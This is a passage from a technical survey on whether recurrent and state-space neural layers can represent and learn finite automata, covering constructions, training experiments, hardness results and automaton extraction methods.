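The matrix A and the vector b can depend on the layer's current input x(t) in any way, but not on the hidden state. The layer applies nonlinear steps only afterwards, to each h(t) separately, and passes the result to the next layer. State-space models, such as Mamba, are one family of such layers.

Two consecutive updates combine into one update of the same form:

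A₂(A₁h + b₁) + b₂ = (A₂A₁)h + (A₂b₁ + b₂).

A computer can therefore combine the updates in a tree, as with transition matrices. The amount of computation depends on A. For a hidden state of 128 numbers, multiplying two full matrices takes about two million multiplications, while multiplying two diagonal matrices, which are zero off the diagonal, takes 128. Practical layers therefore restrict A, and the restriction determines which automata they can represent. Without it, A could be the DFA's transition matrix for the current symbol, so one layer could recognise any regular language, as Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) show in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*.

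*Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists open models that mix linear recurrent layers with attention, including Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3-Next and Qwen 3.5. The paper's own model, also called Olmo Hybrid, has 7 billion parameters and three recurrent layers for every attention layer.

### Factors that are never negative

If A is diagonal, each unit has its own update z ← az + b, as in the layers that Nowak and colleagues analysed. The one-unit parity network has this form, with a = −1 for the symbol 1. But Mamba computes its factors as exponentials, which are always positive, so it cannot use a = −1.

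Suppose a unit starts at 0, and each 1 triggers the update z ← z/2 + 1. On a string of 1s, z takes the values 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, approaching 2. In 32-bit arithmetic it reaches exactly 2 after 25 ones, and further 1s don't change it. If the update is z ← z + 1 instead, the unit counts the 1s, but the readout then has to distinguish odd from even numbers, however large they are. Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn (2024), in *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models*, call this a formidable problem for typical activation functions, particularly after the layer has normalised its output.

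They proved that stacks of diagonal layers with non-negative factors recognise a regular language if and only if it is star-free. The theorem assumes numbers with any number of binary digits before the point but a fixed number after it. This assumption matters because Nowak and colleagues showed that such layers can track parity when they use unsigned integers.

To represent star-free languages, the layers use flip-flops. A unit with a = 0 and b = v overwrites its value with v, and a unit with a = 1 and b = 0 keeps it. Each layer sees the results of the layers below, so a stack can implement the cascade of flip-flops that Krohn and Rhodes's theorem provides for any star-free language. (Mamba's formula only approaches the factors 0 and 1, whereas the theorem allows them exactly.)

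Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on 27 formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols and tested it on strings of 51 to 100. It stayed accurate on all eleven star-free languages and did poorly on the other seven regular languages. It learned the remaining nine, which require unbounded counting, at the training lengths but generalised less well to longer strings.

### What diagonal matrices cannot do with any factors

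Negative or complex factors let diagonal layers count modulo a fixed number. For example, multiplying by e^(2πi/3) rotates a value by a third of a circle, so three steps return it to where it started. But diagonal matrices commute, so they can't represent the moves in the five-cup problem, where order matters.

Merrill and colleagues proved that a fixed number of diagonal layers can compute only what constant-depth threshold circuits (TC⁰) can, if the precision grows with the logarithm of the string's length. This is because multiplying diagonal matrices means multiplying a separate list of numbers for each unit, which these circuits can do. Diagonal layers therefore cannot track all permutations of five objects unless TC⁰ equals NC¹. Kozachinskiy, Opazo and Urrutia (2026), in *Indexing*, cite a matching result by Shakerinava and colleagues that layers with diagonalisable matrices and finite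 precision can track a finite group if and only if it is soluble. Santoni (2026), in *Yggdrasil*, proved without any assumption about circuits that no stack of diagonal layers can track A₅, the group of even permutations of five objects, if each layer reaches only finitely many states.

Merrill and colleagues measured how many layers a model needed to exceed 90% accuracy at a given string length on three 60-element groups: A₅, a soluble non-commutative group, and addition modulo 60. One layer with unrestricted matrices learned all three at every length tested. Transformers, Mamba and S4, an older state-space model, needed more layers as the strings got longer, for both A₅ and the soluble non-commutative group. The circuit limit cannot explain the difficulty with the latter. Mamba's non-negative factors may be part of the explanation in its case, since they rule out any non-trivial group at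 unlimited length.

### Counting to three

Real factors are not enough to count modulo 3, even if they can be negative. A permutation matrix can do it:

P = [0 0 1; 1 0 0; 0 1 0].

The matrix P sends (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0), then to (0, 0, 1), and then back to (1, 0, 0). An eigenvalue of a matrix is a number λ such that the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. Since P³ is the identity, every eigenvalue of P satisfies λ³ = 1, whose solutions are 1 and the two complex numbers −1/2 ± (√3/2)i.

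A triangular matrix has only zeros on one side of the diagonal, and its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, so they are real if the entries are real. On a string of 1s, the layer applies the same matrix at every step. Parts of the state with eigenvalues between −1 and 1 converge to a constant, and a part with eigenvalue −1 alternates between two values. The state therefore either grows without limit or settles into a cycle of length one or two, but counting modulo 3 needs a cycle whose length is a multiple of three.

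Stacking such layers doesn't help. If the first layer alternates between two values, the second receives an input that repeats every two steps, so its behaviour over two steps depends on a product of two triangular matrices, which is again triangular with real eigenvalues. Each layer can therefore at most double the cycle's length. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) used this argument in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* to prove that a stack with finite precision can count modulo a number that is not a power of 2 only if some product of its matrices has an eigenvalue that is not real.

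### Reflections

DeltaNet is a linear recurrent layer with matrices that are not triangular, but cheap to apply. It has

A = I − βkkᵀ,

where the vector k has length 1, and both k and β depend on the input. The layer serves as a memory that stores values under keys. With β = 1, it erases whatever it holds under the key k, and b then writes the new value. All eigenvalues of A are 1 except one, which is 1 − β. With β = 2 that eigenvalue is −1, and A is a reflection, also known as a Householder matrix.

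For k = (1/√2, −1/√2) and β = 2, the matrix I − βkkᵀ is [0 1; 1 0], which is the transition matrix for the symbol 1 in the parity automaton. With β = 1 it is [1/2 1/2; 1/2 1/2], which sends the codes for "even" and "odd" to the same vector and so loses the state. The original DeltaNet computes β with a sigmoid, so β is always below 1 and the eigenvalues are positive. Grazzi and colleagues proved that no finite stack of linear recurrent layers can track parity in finite precision if all eigenvalues are non-negative real numbers, whether or not the matrices are diagonal. To allow negative eigenvalues, they replace β with 2β, which adds no significant computation.

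One reflection swaps two states, and a permutation that moves m states takes at most m − 1 swaps. Grazzi and colleagues used this to show that if every symbol permutes an automaton's states and moves at most m of them, one layer can simulate the automaton with A as a product of up to m − 1 Householder matrices. Two are enough for the matrix P.

Automata with resets are harder to represent. For "ends in 1", the transition matrix [0 0; 1 1] sends the vector (1, 1) to (0, 2), which is longer by a factor of √2. Products of DeltaNet's matrices never lengthen a vector, which keeps the layer stable but rules out this transition matrix. Instead, the layer has to reset by setting A to zero and b to the code of the new state. Producing a zero matrix requires multiplying as many of DeltaNet's matrices as there are units. Gated DeltaNet, a later version that also multiplies the whole state by a number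 between 0 and 1, can get close to a zero matrix in one step.

A stack of layers that all use products of this kind can recognise any regular language in finite precision. Grazzi and colleagues' proof again uses Krohn and Rhodes's cascade, and may need up to 2ⁿ layers for an automaton with n states. They conjecture that the number of layers can be reduced to at most linear in n.

They also tested the change from β to 2β, and a similar change to Mamba, on models trained on sequences of 3 to 40 symbols and tested on sequences of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best parity score from three runs rose from 0.000 to 1.000 for Mamba and from 0.017 to 1.000 for DeltaNet. On modular arithmetic without brackets, where real diagonal matrices are not enough, Mamba's score rose only from 0.095 to 0.241, while DeltaNet's rose from 0.314 to 0.971.

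For permutations of five objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with the change fully learned the task when every input was a swap or the identity. When inputs could be any permutation, no model tested got whole sequences of 30 symbols right, although the training sequences had 32. Spreading each permutation over four input symbols gave a five-layer DeltaNet more updates per permutation, and it then succeeded on sequences of up to about 50 permutations.

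### More reflections per symbol

In *DeltaProduct*, Siems, Carstensen and colleagues (2025) build the extra updates into the layer, making A a product of several Householder matrices for each symbol. The computation grows in proportion to their number. They trained one-layer models on sequences of up to 128 permutations and tested them on up to 512. Permutations of three objects required two factors for reliable results beyond the training length, and permutations of five required four, as the theorem suggests. But two factors were enough for permutations of four objects and for A₅, although the count of swaps gives three and four respectively.

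This is because the 24 permutations of four objects correspond to the rotations of a cube, which permute its four long diagonals, and A₅ corresponds to the 60 rotations of a dodecahedron. Any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections. Siems and colleagues found signs of this solution in a model trained on four objects. In one head (one of several parallel copies of the recurrence), both values of β were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three dimensions accounted for over 95% of the variation in the keys k.

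In theory, extra layers can substitute for extra factors. To count 1s modulo 3 with single reflections, the first layer can track the parity of the number of 1s, while the second stores an angle that starts at 20°. The second layer reflects the angle across the horizontal axis at each odd-numbered 1 and across a line at 60° at each even-numbered 1. Over six 1s, the angle goes to 340°, 140°, 220°, 260°, 100° and back to 20°. The readout can assign 20° and 220° to the count 0, 340° and 260° to 1, and 140° and 100° to 2.

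Grazzi and colleagues proved that two layers of this kind can count modulo any number, and Siems and colleagues extended the proof to the symmetries of any regular polygon. The symmetries of a triangle correspond to the permutations of three objects, so the proof covers these permutations too. But when Siems and colleagues trained a two-layer DeltaNet on them, it did poorly, and it took three layers to succeed. On permutations of four objects, even a five-layer DeltaNet failed.

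### Permutation matrices and stored transitions

PD-SSM (Terzić et al., 2025) uses matrices with a single nonzero entry in each column. A DFA's transition matrices have the same form, so one layer can reproduce any transition table. Multiplying two such matrices takes little computation, because each column only requires looking up where the second matrix sends the first matrix's nonzero entry.

Yggdrasil, which Santoni introduced in November 2026, instead stores many matrices in each layer and selects one at every step. The selection depends on the current symbol and the state of the layer below, but not on the layer's own state, so the update stays linear and training can still run in parallel. The matrices combine rotations with factors between −1 and 1 and, like DeltaNet's, never lengthen a vector.

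Santoni's construction for five objects uses the vector v = (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2). The state h starts at zero, and each symbol updates it by h ← Πh + Πv − v, where Π is the symbol's permutation matrix. After any string, h + v is v with its entries rearranged by all the permutations so far. The entries are distinct, so the readout can identify the combined permutation. All the numbers are small integers, so no rounding errors occur.

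Santoni also showed why the selection should depend on the layer below. To recognize binary strings that begin with 0, a model must change its state on the first symbol but leave it unchanged when the same symbol appears later. A single layer that selects its matrix by the symbol alone cannot do this if its matrices never lengthen a vector and it reaches finitely many states. If a lower layer marks the first position, the upper layer can store the first symbol and keep it. More generally, at most ℓ + 1 such routed layers are needed to simulate a cascade of ℓ components, each of which only permutes or resets its states, so Yggdrasil can simulate every finite automaton.

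Santoni trained several architectures on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. The table gives their accuracy on the final answer. S₅ stands for all permutations of five objects, and in the cycle task the model tracks steps around a ring of five positions.

| Model | Form of A | Parity | Cycle | A₅ | S₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | not linear | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
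| Transformer | no recurrence | 0.506 | 0.238 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Mamba-2 | diagonal | 0.569 | 0.650 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Gated DeltaNet | one Householder factor | 0.999 | 0.615 | 0.999 | 0.018 |
| DeltaProduct | two factors | 1.000 | 0.713 | 0.999 | 0.688 |
| DeltaProduct | four factors | 1.000 | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.935 |
| PD-SSM | one entry per column | 0.807 | 0.986 | 0.020 | 0.009 |
| Yggdrasil | selected from a bank | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
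| Chance | | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.017 | 0.008 |

Some of the models failed on tasks they can represent. PD-SSM can represent S₅ with a single layer of five units, by the same construction as Yggdrasil, but its accuracy was at chance. DeltaProduct with two factors can rotate a plane by a fifth of a circle, which is all the cycle task needs, but it scored only 0.713, and two more factors did not improve this. Each architecture had only eight trials to find good training settings, and the figures are for the best of three runs, so another training procedure might succeed. Chung and colleagues proved that linear updates cannot correct errors between the codes of different states, so a model that learns the right matrices only approximately will still drift on long strings.

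### Combining recurrence with attention

A recurrent layer compresses everything it has read into a state of fixed size. Kozachinskiy and colleagues studied a task in which the input is a string of n bits followed by a position i, and the answer is the i-th bit. Because i comes after the bits, a recurrent layer has to store all of them. As n grows, no fixed number of small recurrent layers, linear or not, can do this, even with exact real numbers. One small attention layer can, because it still has access to every earlier position. In their experiments with 64 bits, Mamba models and nonlinear recurrent networks of up to four layers consistently failed.

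Steifer (2026) combines this lookup with parity in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*. The model reads n bits and then a position, and must output the exclusive-or of the bit at that position and the parity of the whole string. For 1101 and position 3, the bit is 0 and the number of 1s is odd, so the answer is 1. With a fixed number of bits per stored number, a hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers can answer in a single pass if its width grows with log n. A model of similar width with only attention layers must first write a number of intermediate symbols that grows at least as fast as some power of n. A model with only Gated DeltaNet layers needs a state of at least n − 1 bits, however many intermediate symbols it writes.

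Steifer's hybrid is modelled on Qwen3-Next. According to Merrill and colleagues, the recurrent layers in Qwen3-Next, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear do not replace β with 2β, so they have no negative eigenvalues. Steifer tracks parity in such a layer by writing every bit twice, so that a 1 triggers two updates. But a result of Grazzi and colleagues implies that the product of the two update matrices still has only eigenvalues between 0 and 1, so in exact arithmetic the double update cannot keep swapping two states. The construction must therefore rely on rounding of the stored state. Steifer notes that with negative eigenvalues, the separation holds without doubling the bits.

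Olmo Hybrid includes negative eigenvalues. Merrill and colleagues proved that such hybrids can solve problems related to code evaluation that neither attention nor Gated DeltaNet can solve alone. As Steifer points out, their proof assumes precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length, and the part that shows attention alone cannot solve these problems depends on an unproved conjecture about circuits.

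They also compared Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3, a similar model that has attention layers restricted to recent positions instead of recurrent layers. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. On RULER, a test of long inputs, it scored 76.9 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3 with the same method of extending the context. These gains do not show that the hybrid tracks states as the theorems allow, because neither test isolates the ability to follow an automaton. The two models also differ in the whole type of layer, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of negative eigenvalues from that of the recurrent memory itself.

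## Does a construction show that training will find the automaton?

An exact construction proves that suitable weights exist. Nowak and colleagues state plainly that their theorems establish no more than this, and make no claim about whether training could find such weights. Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them by gradient descent, which follows the slope of the loss, a measure of the network's error on the training data. To get from "representable" to "learnable", one has to add three premises:

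- No inexact network has a lower loss than the exact one.
- Gradient descent reaches a network with the lowest loss.
- Every network with that loss is also right on strings outside the training data.

None of them follows from the construction, and each can fail.

### Inexact networks with a lower loss

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, tested the premise about the loss on aⁿbⁿ, a non-regular language that an LSTM can recognise by counting. They built such an LSTM by hand, with three memory cells and weights of 127 that hold its gates at 0 or 1. The network's task was to predict the next symbol, and it gives the right probabilities for every n.

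They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, varying the amount of data, the initial weights and the regularization method. The network with the lowest loss on held-out strings had trained on strings with n up to 21. It handled every n up to 72, but from n = 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. For n from 1 to 1,500, it correctly predicted 77.3% of the symbols that are determined by the ones before them.

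More training would not have helped. The lowest cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicting symbols, rounded to 0.358 both near the hand-built network and near the best trained one. It was slightly lower, 0.357, near a network trained without early stopping, although test accuracy there was only about 65%. This is because the training strings are a random sample. In the grammar that generates them, each a is followed by another a with probability 0.7, but no training string has more than 21 a's. A network that predicts b with certainty after the 21st a therefore has a lower loss than one that gives the true probabilities.

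The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss based on the weights' absolute values (L1) or their squares (L2). Both make the problem worse here because the exact network has large weights. At the weakest L2 setting, the lowest loss near the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one. Part of this gap comes from using weights of 127. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sigmoid outputs exactly 1 once its input exceeds about 17, so weights of 18 would work practically as well and cut the L2 penalty about fiftyfold. The penalty would still be more than ten times the trained network's.

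Lan and colleagues replaced these penalties with one based on minimum description length (MDL), the principle that the best model gives the shortest description of the model and the data together. They write each weight as a fraction, so that 2/5 takes 13 bits and a weight with many digits takes far more. A large whole number such as 127 can therefore take fewer bits than a small number with many digits. The total description length was about 3,920 bits for the hand-built network and 5,880 near the trained one. No other point they examined around the hand-built network had a lower total, but they could examine only a two-dimensional slice of the possible weights.

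The number of bits jumps as a weight changes, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead used an evolutionary search, which found small networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and several other languages. They proved that these networks are correct on strings of any length.

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started such a search from exact networks for six languages, including nested brackets and a fragment of English. The final network's test loss was never more than 2.0% above the theoretical optimum with MDL, but was up to 39.4% above it with L1, L2 or no regularisation.

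MDL does not always keep the exact network either. For brackets of two types, the search replaced an exact network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits. The smaller network needs about 9 more bits to describe the training data, so the total description length is still lower, but the network's test loss is 2.0% above the optimum. If those extra bits grew in proportion to the data, the exact network would have the lower total only with about 30 times as many strings.

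Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from exact weights on three of the languages. On brackets of one type, the test loss rose from 0.8% above the optimum to 1.0% without regularisation, 5.0% with L1 and 4.4% with L2. On aⁿbⁿ it never rose more than 0.5% above the optimum. We can infer little about long strings from these small changes, because the test loss weights each string by its probability, and strings with more than 20 a's make up less than 0.1% of the total weight.

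None of these languages is regular, and the networks had to match probabilities. The premise about the loss is safer for a finite automaton with noise-free yes-or-no labels. An exact network can then bring the loss as close to zero as any network can by enlarging its readout weights. But the same is true of every network that labels the training strings correctly, including one that has memorised them.

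### How states merge during training

Training on parity can nevertheless produce a network that works on strings far longer than those in its training set. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained a recurrent network with 100 ReLU units on all binary strings of up to ten symbols. The loss fell to zero on these strings and on strings of up to 10,000 symbols.

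The study tracked the network's hidden states through training, counting two strings as reaching the same state if they produced nearly the same hidden vector. At first the network built a tree with a separate state for almost every training string, which amounts to memorisation. States began to merge at about the time the training loss reached zero. Once enough had merged for every transition to lead to an existing state, the network had become a finite automaton, and its errors disappeared on strings of all lengths at the same time.

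Hidden states merge because the network's output depends continuously on them. The strings 1 and 111 have the same parity, so they need the same answer on every continuation. Suppose their hidden states are close together, and the network answers correctly from the state for 1 but not from the state for 111. Moving the state for 111 towards the state for 1 moves its outputs towards the right answers, so gradient descent tends to pull the two states together. For 1 and 11, which need opposite answers, the same move would increase the loss.

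To make this precise, van Rossem and Saxe model a pair of nearby hidden states as two vectors that training can move freely, followed by a smooth output function for each of the N continuations in the data. In this model the distance between the two states ends at exactly zero if both of these conditions hold:

- the right answers agree on all N continuations
- C < N · Gⁿ⁻ᵐ

C is a constant that depends on the architecture, m is the length of the shorter of the two strings, and n is the length of the shortest continuation. G is the factor by which one update of the untrained network changes distances between hidden states, and small initial weights make it less than 1. Merging therefore requires enough data and small initial weights. For the same number of continuations, longer strings merge more easily than shorter ones.

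The experiments are consistent with this explanation. All 103,460 pairs that merged had the same correct answers on every continuation. With too little data or large initial weights, networks still learned the training strings perfectly but did no better than chance on strings of 100 symbols. The change from chance to perfect accuracy was abrupt. Many short strings never merged, so the final automaton had far more than two states, though it was equivalent to the minimal one. Van Rossem and Saxe found similar results with tanh units and with randomly generated automata. In a transformer trained on modular subtraction, attention patterns merged but hidden states did not.

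If two strings agree on every continuation in the data, they are Nerode equivalent only with respect to those continuations. A finite automaton can fit all strings up to a length equal to the number of states in the target automaton and still be wrong, although Van Rossem and Saxe argue that it must be correct. The parity automaton has two states, so the length would be two, but an automaton that tracks parity for two symbols and then always answers "even" fits all of those strings. By Rabin and Scott's bound, the length needed also depends on the number of states in the learned automaton, which nobody knows before training.

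### A two-unit network that learns to add

A correct solution is easier to find if it doesn't depend on exact weight values. Anselmi (2026), in *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, trained an Elman network with just two tanh units to add binary numbers. This task needs only a two-state automaton with outputs, which reads the two numbers from the right, one pair of digits at a time, and uses its state to store the carry. Cross-entropy can always fall further as the weights grow, so Anselmi used a "dead-zone" loss that can reach exactly zero. Training found working weights even with only 16 examples, the sums of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 3.

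Anselmi then proved that such a network adds numbers of any length correctly. Anselmi identified separate regions of hidden states and showed that every update maps each region into the interior of the correct one, as in the stable encodings of automata. These conditions still hold after small changes to the weights, so the exact solutions fill a region of weight space rather than being isolated points. Anselmi also constructed exact solutions with three and four units.

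Anselmi infers from this that suitable training "inevitably" converges to an exact solution. This does not follow, because gradient descent may rarely or never enter a region with positive volume. Anselmi's claims that every discrete task has such a region and that training can reach it are conjectures.

In exact arithmetic, a counter for aⁿbⁿ cannot tolerate small errors in its steps, because they add up. That could be one reason training finds exact solutions more readily for parity and addition than for aⁿbⁿ, though no experiment here isolates this effect.

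### Several automata fit the same data

Infinitely many regular languages fit any finite set of labelled strings, since changing the label of a string outside the set gives another language that fits. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, give a less artificial example. They trained small recurrent networks to control a device that moves over an unlimited grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The training data show every action of a correct controller but not its internal states. The main type of network they trained is second-order and has no activation function.

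Some of these networks learned to add 5,000-digit binary numbers from 25 recorded additions of numbers with at most three digits. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers that consist entirely of 1s takes 50,070,010 consecutive correct actions. An ordinary recurrent network and a GRU also added numbers of that length.

The data did not guarantee this result, because Papazov and colleagues constructed a faulty controller that behaves identically to the correct one on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. The faulty controller has 14 states, and the correct one has 11. Of the trained configurations large enough to represent the faulty controller, five out of six passed the tests at 5,000 digits. The result was the same for multiplication, which they tested up to 1,000 digits. Something in the training procedure must therefore favour the correct rule, but they leave open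 what it is and how reliable it is.

In this case the correct controller is also the smaller one, so a learner that always chose the smallest automaton consistent with the data would avoid the mistake. For regular languages, this strategy works in the long run. The learner can go through all DFAs in order of size and keep the first that fits the labels so far. If every string eventually appears with its label, some string will eventually rule out each wrong DFA that comes before the correct one in the order. But this search scales poorly, because the number of DFAs grows faster than exponentially with the number of states.

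### Hardness of learning automata

*On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) traces the first hardness results for learning DFAs to Angluin and Gold in 1978 and to Pitt and Warmuth in 1993. It is NP-hard to find the smallest DFA that fits a given set of labelled strings, or even one whose size is at most a fixed power of the smallest, so no algorithm can do either in polynomial time unless P equals NP. But these results apply to learners that must output a DFA, whereas a neural network only has to predict the labels.

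Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant closed this gap with a theorem published in 1994. They used the PAC model, in which a learner receives labelled strings from an unknown distribution and must predict the labels of new strings from the same distribution. They considered DFAs that accept only strings of length N and whose number of states is at most some fixed power of N. If a polynomial-time learner could predict the labels of all such DFAs even slightly better than chance, it could be used to break the RSA cryptosystem or to factor Blum integers, which are products of two primes of a certain kind. Anyone can produce labelled examples of decryption by encrypting messages with a public key. With a suitable encoding, a DFA of moderate size can compute a bit of the decrypted message, so a successful learner could break the encryption. The theorem covers neural networks because it places no restriction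 on the form of the learner's predictor.

More detailed labels do not remove the obstacle. In *Hardness of Learning Regular Languages in the Next Symbol Prediction Setting*, Bhattamishra, Blunsom and Kanade (2025) consider a learner that sees only strings in the language, but is told after every symbol whether the string so far is in the language and which symbols could come next. They define a new language by adding one symbol to each string of length N and accepting the result if the added symbol is 1 or the original DFA accepts the original string. Before the N-th symbol, either symbol can always follow, so the extra labels give the learner no information. After the N-th symbol, a 0 can follow only if the original DFA accepts, so the learner finds out only what an ordinary label would have told it. A fast learner in this setting would therefore also be a fast learner in the ordinary one.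 Bhattamishra and colleagues correct their 2023 workshop paper, which had claimed the opposite.

These theorems concern families of automata that grow with the length of the strings, under distributions chosen to make learning hard, so they do not imply that parity is hard to learn. Whether DFAs with random transitions and accepting states are hard to learn is still open, according to *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata*, which also lists positive results for "simple" DFAs under a special distribution. But *On the Hardness of Learning Regular Expressions* (2025) proves, again under unproved assumptions, that languages with short regular expressions are hard to learn even under the uniform distribution. For arbitrary distributions, its proof needs only one of three assumptions: that certain simple pseudorandom generators are secure, that random instances of a logic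 puzzle called K-SAT are hard, or that a sparse form of parity is hard to learn from noisy labels.

### Tests across many languages

Neither the merging theory nor the hardness theorems predict how often ordinary training succeeds. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, tested this on 18 languages, seven of them regular. They trained tanh recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers, each with five layers and about 64,000 weights, on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. About half of all strings were outside the language, and many of these were made by applying a few random edits to a member, which makes them hard to tell apart from members.

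The table gives accuracy on six of the regular languages. The first number in each cell is the mean of ten runs with the most successful training objective, with training monitored on strings of at most 40 symbols. The second is the best of 40 runs with training monitored on strings of up to 80 symbols.

| Language | Transformer | Recurrent network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with 1 | 0.98 / 1.00 | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.94 / 1.00 |
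| 01 repeated | 0.72 / 0.86 | 0.97 / 1.00 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| Odd number of 1s | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 1.00 |
| Arithmetic modulo 5 | 0.69 / 0.88 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.98 / 1.00 |
| Two bracket types, depth at most 3 | 0.70 / 0.82 | 0.95 / 1.00 | 0.91 / 0.98 |
| Moves on a ring of five positions | 0.84 / 0.93 | 0.93 / 0.93 | 0.90 / 0.93 |

On the parity task, the recurrent network averaged 0.71 across runs and reached 1.00 in its best run. Training sometimes finds weights that work at every length tested, but a single run can't be relied on to do so.

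Butoi and colleagues call the best result a measure of expressivity. A perfect score suggests that suitable weights exist, but they may also exist when the score is imperfect. In the ring task, for example, each string is a series of steps followed by a digit, and it belongs to the language if the digit matches the final position. A small DFA recognises this language, so a recurrent network of this size can represent it, yet none of the 40 runs scored above 0.93. The networks learned the format but accepted strings that end in the wrong digit. Larger models and more training data did not help.

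Only one non-regular language, the set of strings with more 1s than 0s, led to perfect scores. Butoi and colleagues also tried adding next-symbol labels to the training objective. These labels were crucial for the recurrent network on one language but harmful in other cases. Training on yes-or-no labels alone was most often best.

Such comparisons can mislead about why a language is hard. In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026), Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues ask how a model's error on one part of an automaton depends on how often that part occurs in the training data. The usual approach is to generate data from many probabilistic automata and compare those in which a given state, for example, is rare with those in which it is common. But the two groups also tend to differ in other ways, such as the lengths of their strings.

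Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead fix the number of occurrences. They replace each transition probability with a list with one entry for each possible number of occurrences, and define multiplication so that the counts add up along a path. Summing over paths gives the probability of every total, so they can choose a total for any automaton and sample data with exactly that total.

For random automata with 50 states and ten symbols, the two methods showed opposite effects at low frequencies. In the ordinary comparison, the error on a symbol rose with its frequency up to about 250 occurrences and then fell. It rose at first because the automata that naturally produced few occurrences of a symbol were easier to learn. When the frequency was set directly, more examples reduced the error from the start.

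Frequency is not the only factor. In an automaton that contains a parity task, a transformer's error levelled off with more examples of that task, while an LSTM's error fell to about a tenth of the transformer's. Some states in a single 40-state automaton were also much harder to learn than others. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each architecture at only one size and do not present the results as a thorough comparison of the two.

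### What a construction contributes to training

When a recurrent network fails on the ring task, the fault must lie in the training procedure or the data, because the construction shows that suitable weights exist. For parity, diagonal layers with non-negative factors have no suitable weights in floating-point arithmetic, so longer training cannot help and the architecture has to change.

Theory has led to such changes, and Steifer counts DeltaProduct among the results of this line of work. *Rational Transductors* (2026) adds a weighted automaton to a transformer so that the combined model can represent every regular language. The paper also argues that gradient descent can reach these solutions, but that argument depends on separate theorems about optimisation.

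A construction can also supply the initial weights, so gradient descent does not have to find the exact solution. But if other weights give a lower loss, further training moves the network away from that solution, as it did in Abudy and colleagues' experiments. The saturated units of a stable encoding also respond only weakly to training.

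## Can an automaton be read out of a trained network?

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from their network throughout training by treating strings with nearly the same hidden vector as one state. This works for a parity network whose states merge almost exactly. In other networks, equivalent strings have hidden vectors that are only roughly alike, so an extraction method needs a rule for grouping them. Any correct network has a decoder to the minimal DFA, but writing down that decoder requires already knowing the DFA.

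### Cutting up the space of hidden states

The oldest methods divide the space of hidden states into cells and treat each cell as a state. Giles, Miller and colleagues did this in 1992, and Omlin and Giles described the procedure in more detail in 1996. They cut the range of each unit into q equal intervals, so d units give qᵈ cells, and then explore:

1. Make the cell that contains the network's initial hidden vector the start state.
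2. From that vector, feed the network each symbol in turn and record which cell the new hidden vector falls into.
3. If the cell is new, add it as a state and repeat step 2 from the vector that first reached it.
4. When no new cells turn up, mark a cell as accepting if the network accepts at its recorded vector, and minimise the resulting DFA.

The sigmoid parity network with weight strength H = 8 is a simple test. With q = 2, each unit is either low or high. The start vector (1, 0) is in the cell (high, low). An input of 0 leads to (0.982, 0.018), which is in the same cell, and a 1 leads to (0.018, 0.982), which is in the cell (low, high). From there, a 0 leads to the same cell and a 1 leads back to the first. These transitions form the two-state parity DFA. With q = 50, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.979, 0.021) fall into different cells, so the automaton has superfluous states, which minimisation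 removes. If the grid is so coarse that one cell contains both "even" and "odd" vectors, no later step can separate them.

A grid becomes impractical in larger networks. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, tried one with q = 2 on networks where even the smallest grid had 2⁵⁰ cells. The exploration was still incomplete after 1,000 seconds. It had often found more than 60,000 states, and the partial automata could process almost no strings of 1,000 symbols.

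Clustering adapts the cells to the data. The k-means algorithm groups the hidden vectors from a sample of strings into k clusters, each around its own mean. A vote among the vectors in each cluster then determines whether the cluster accepts and where each symbol leads. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, tested this method with k = 20 on the Tomita languages, seven small regular languages from 1982 that are now the standard benchmark for extraction. The method recovered the correct DFA for the first six. The seventh language consists of strings with a block of b's, a block of a's, another of b's and another of a's, any of which may be empty. For this language, the extracted automata agreed with the network on only 57.35% of test strings, and the smallest automaton had a single state, so it classified every string the same way.

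Both methods produce the right automaton if all the hidden vectors in a cell lead to the same outputs for every continuation of the input. Neither method tests this, since one follows a single vector from each cell and the other takes a majority vote.

### Kolen's objection
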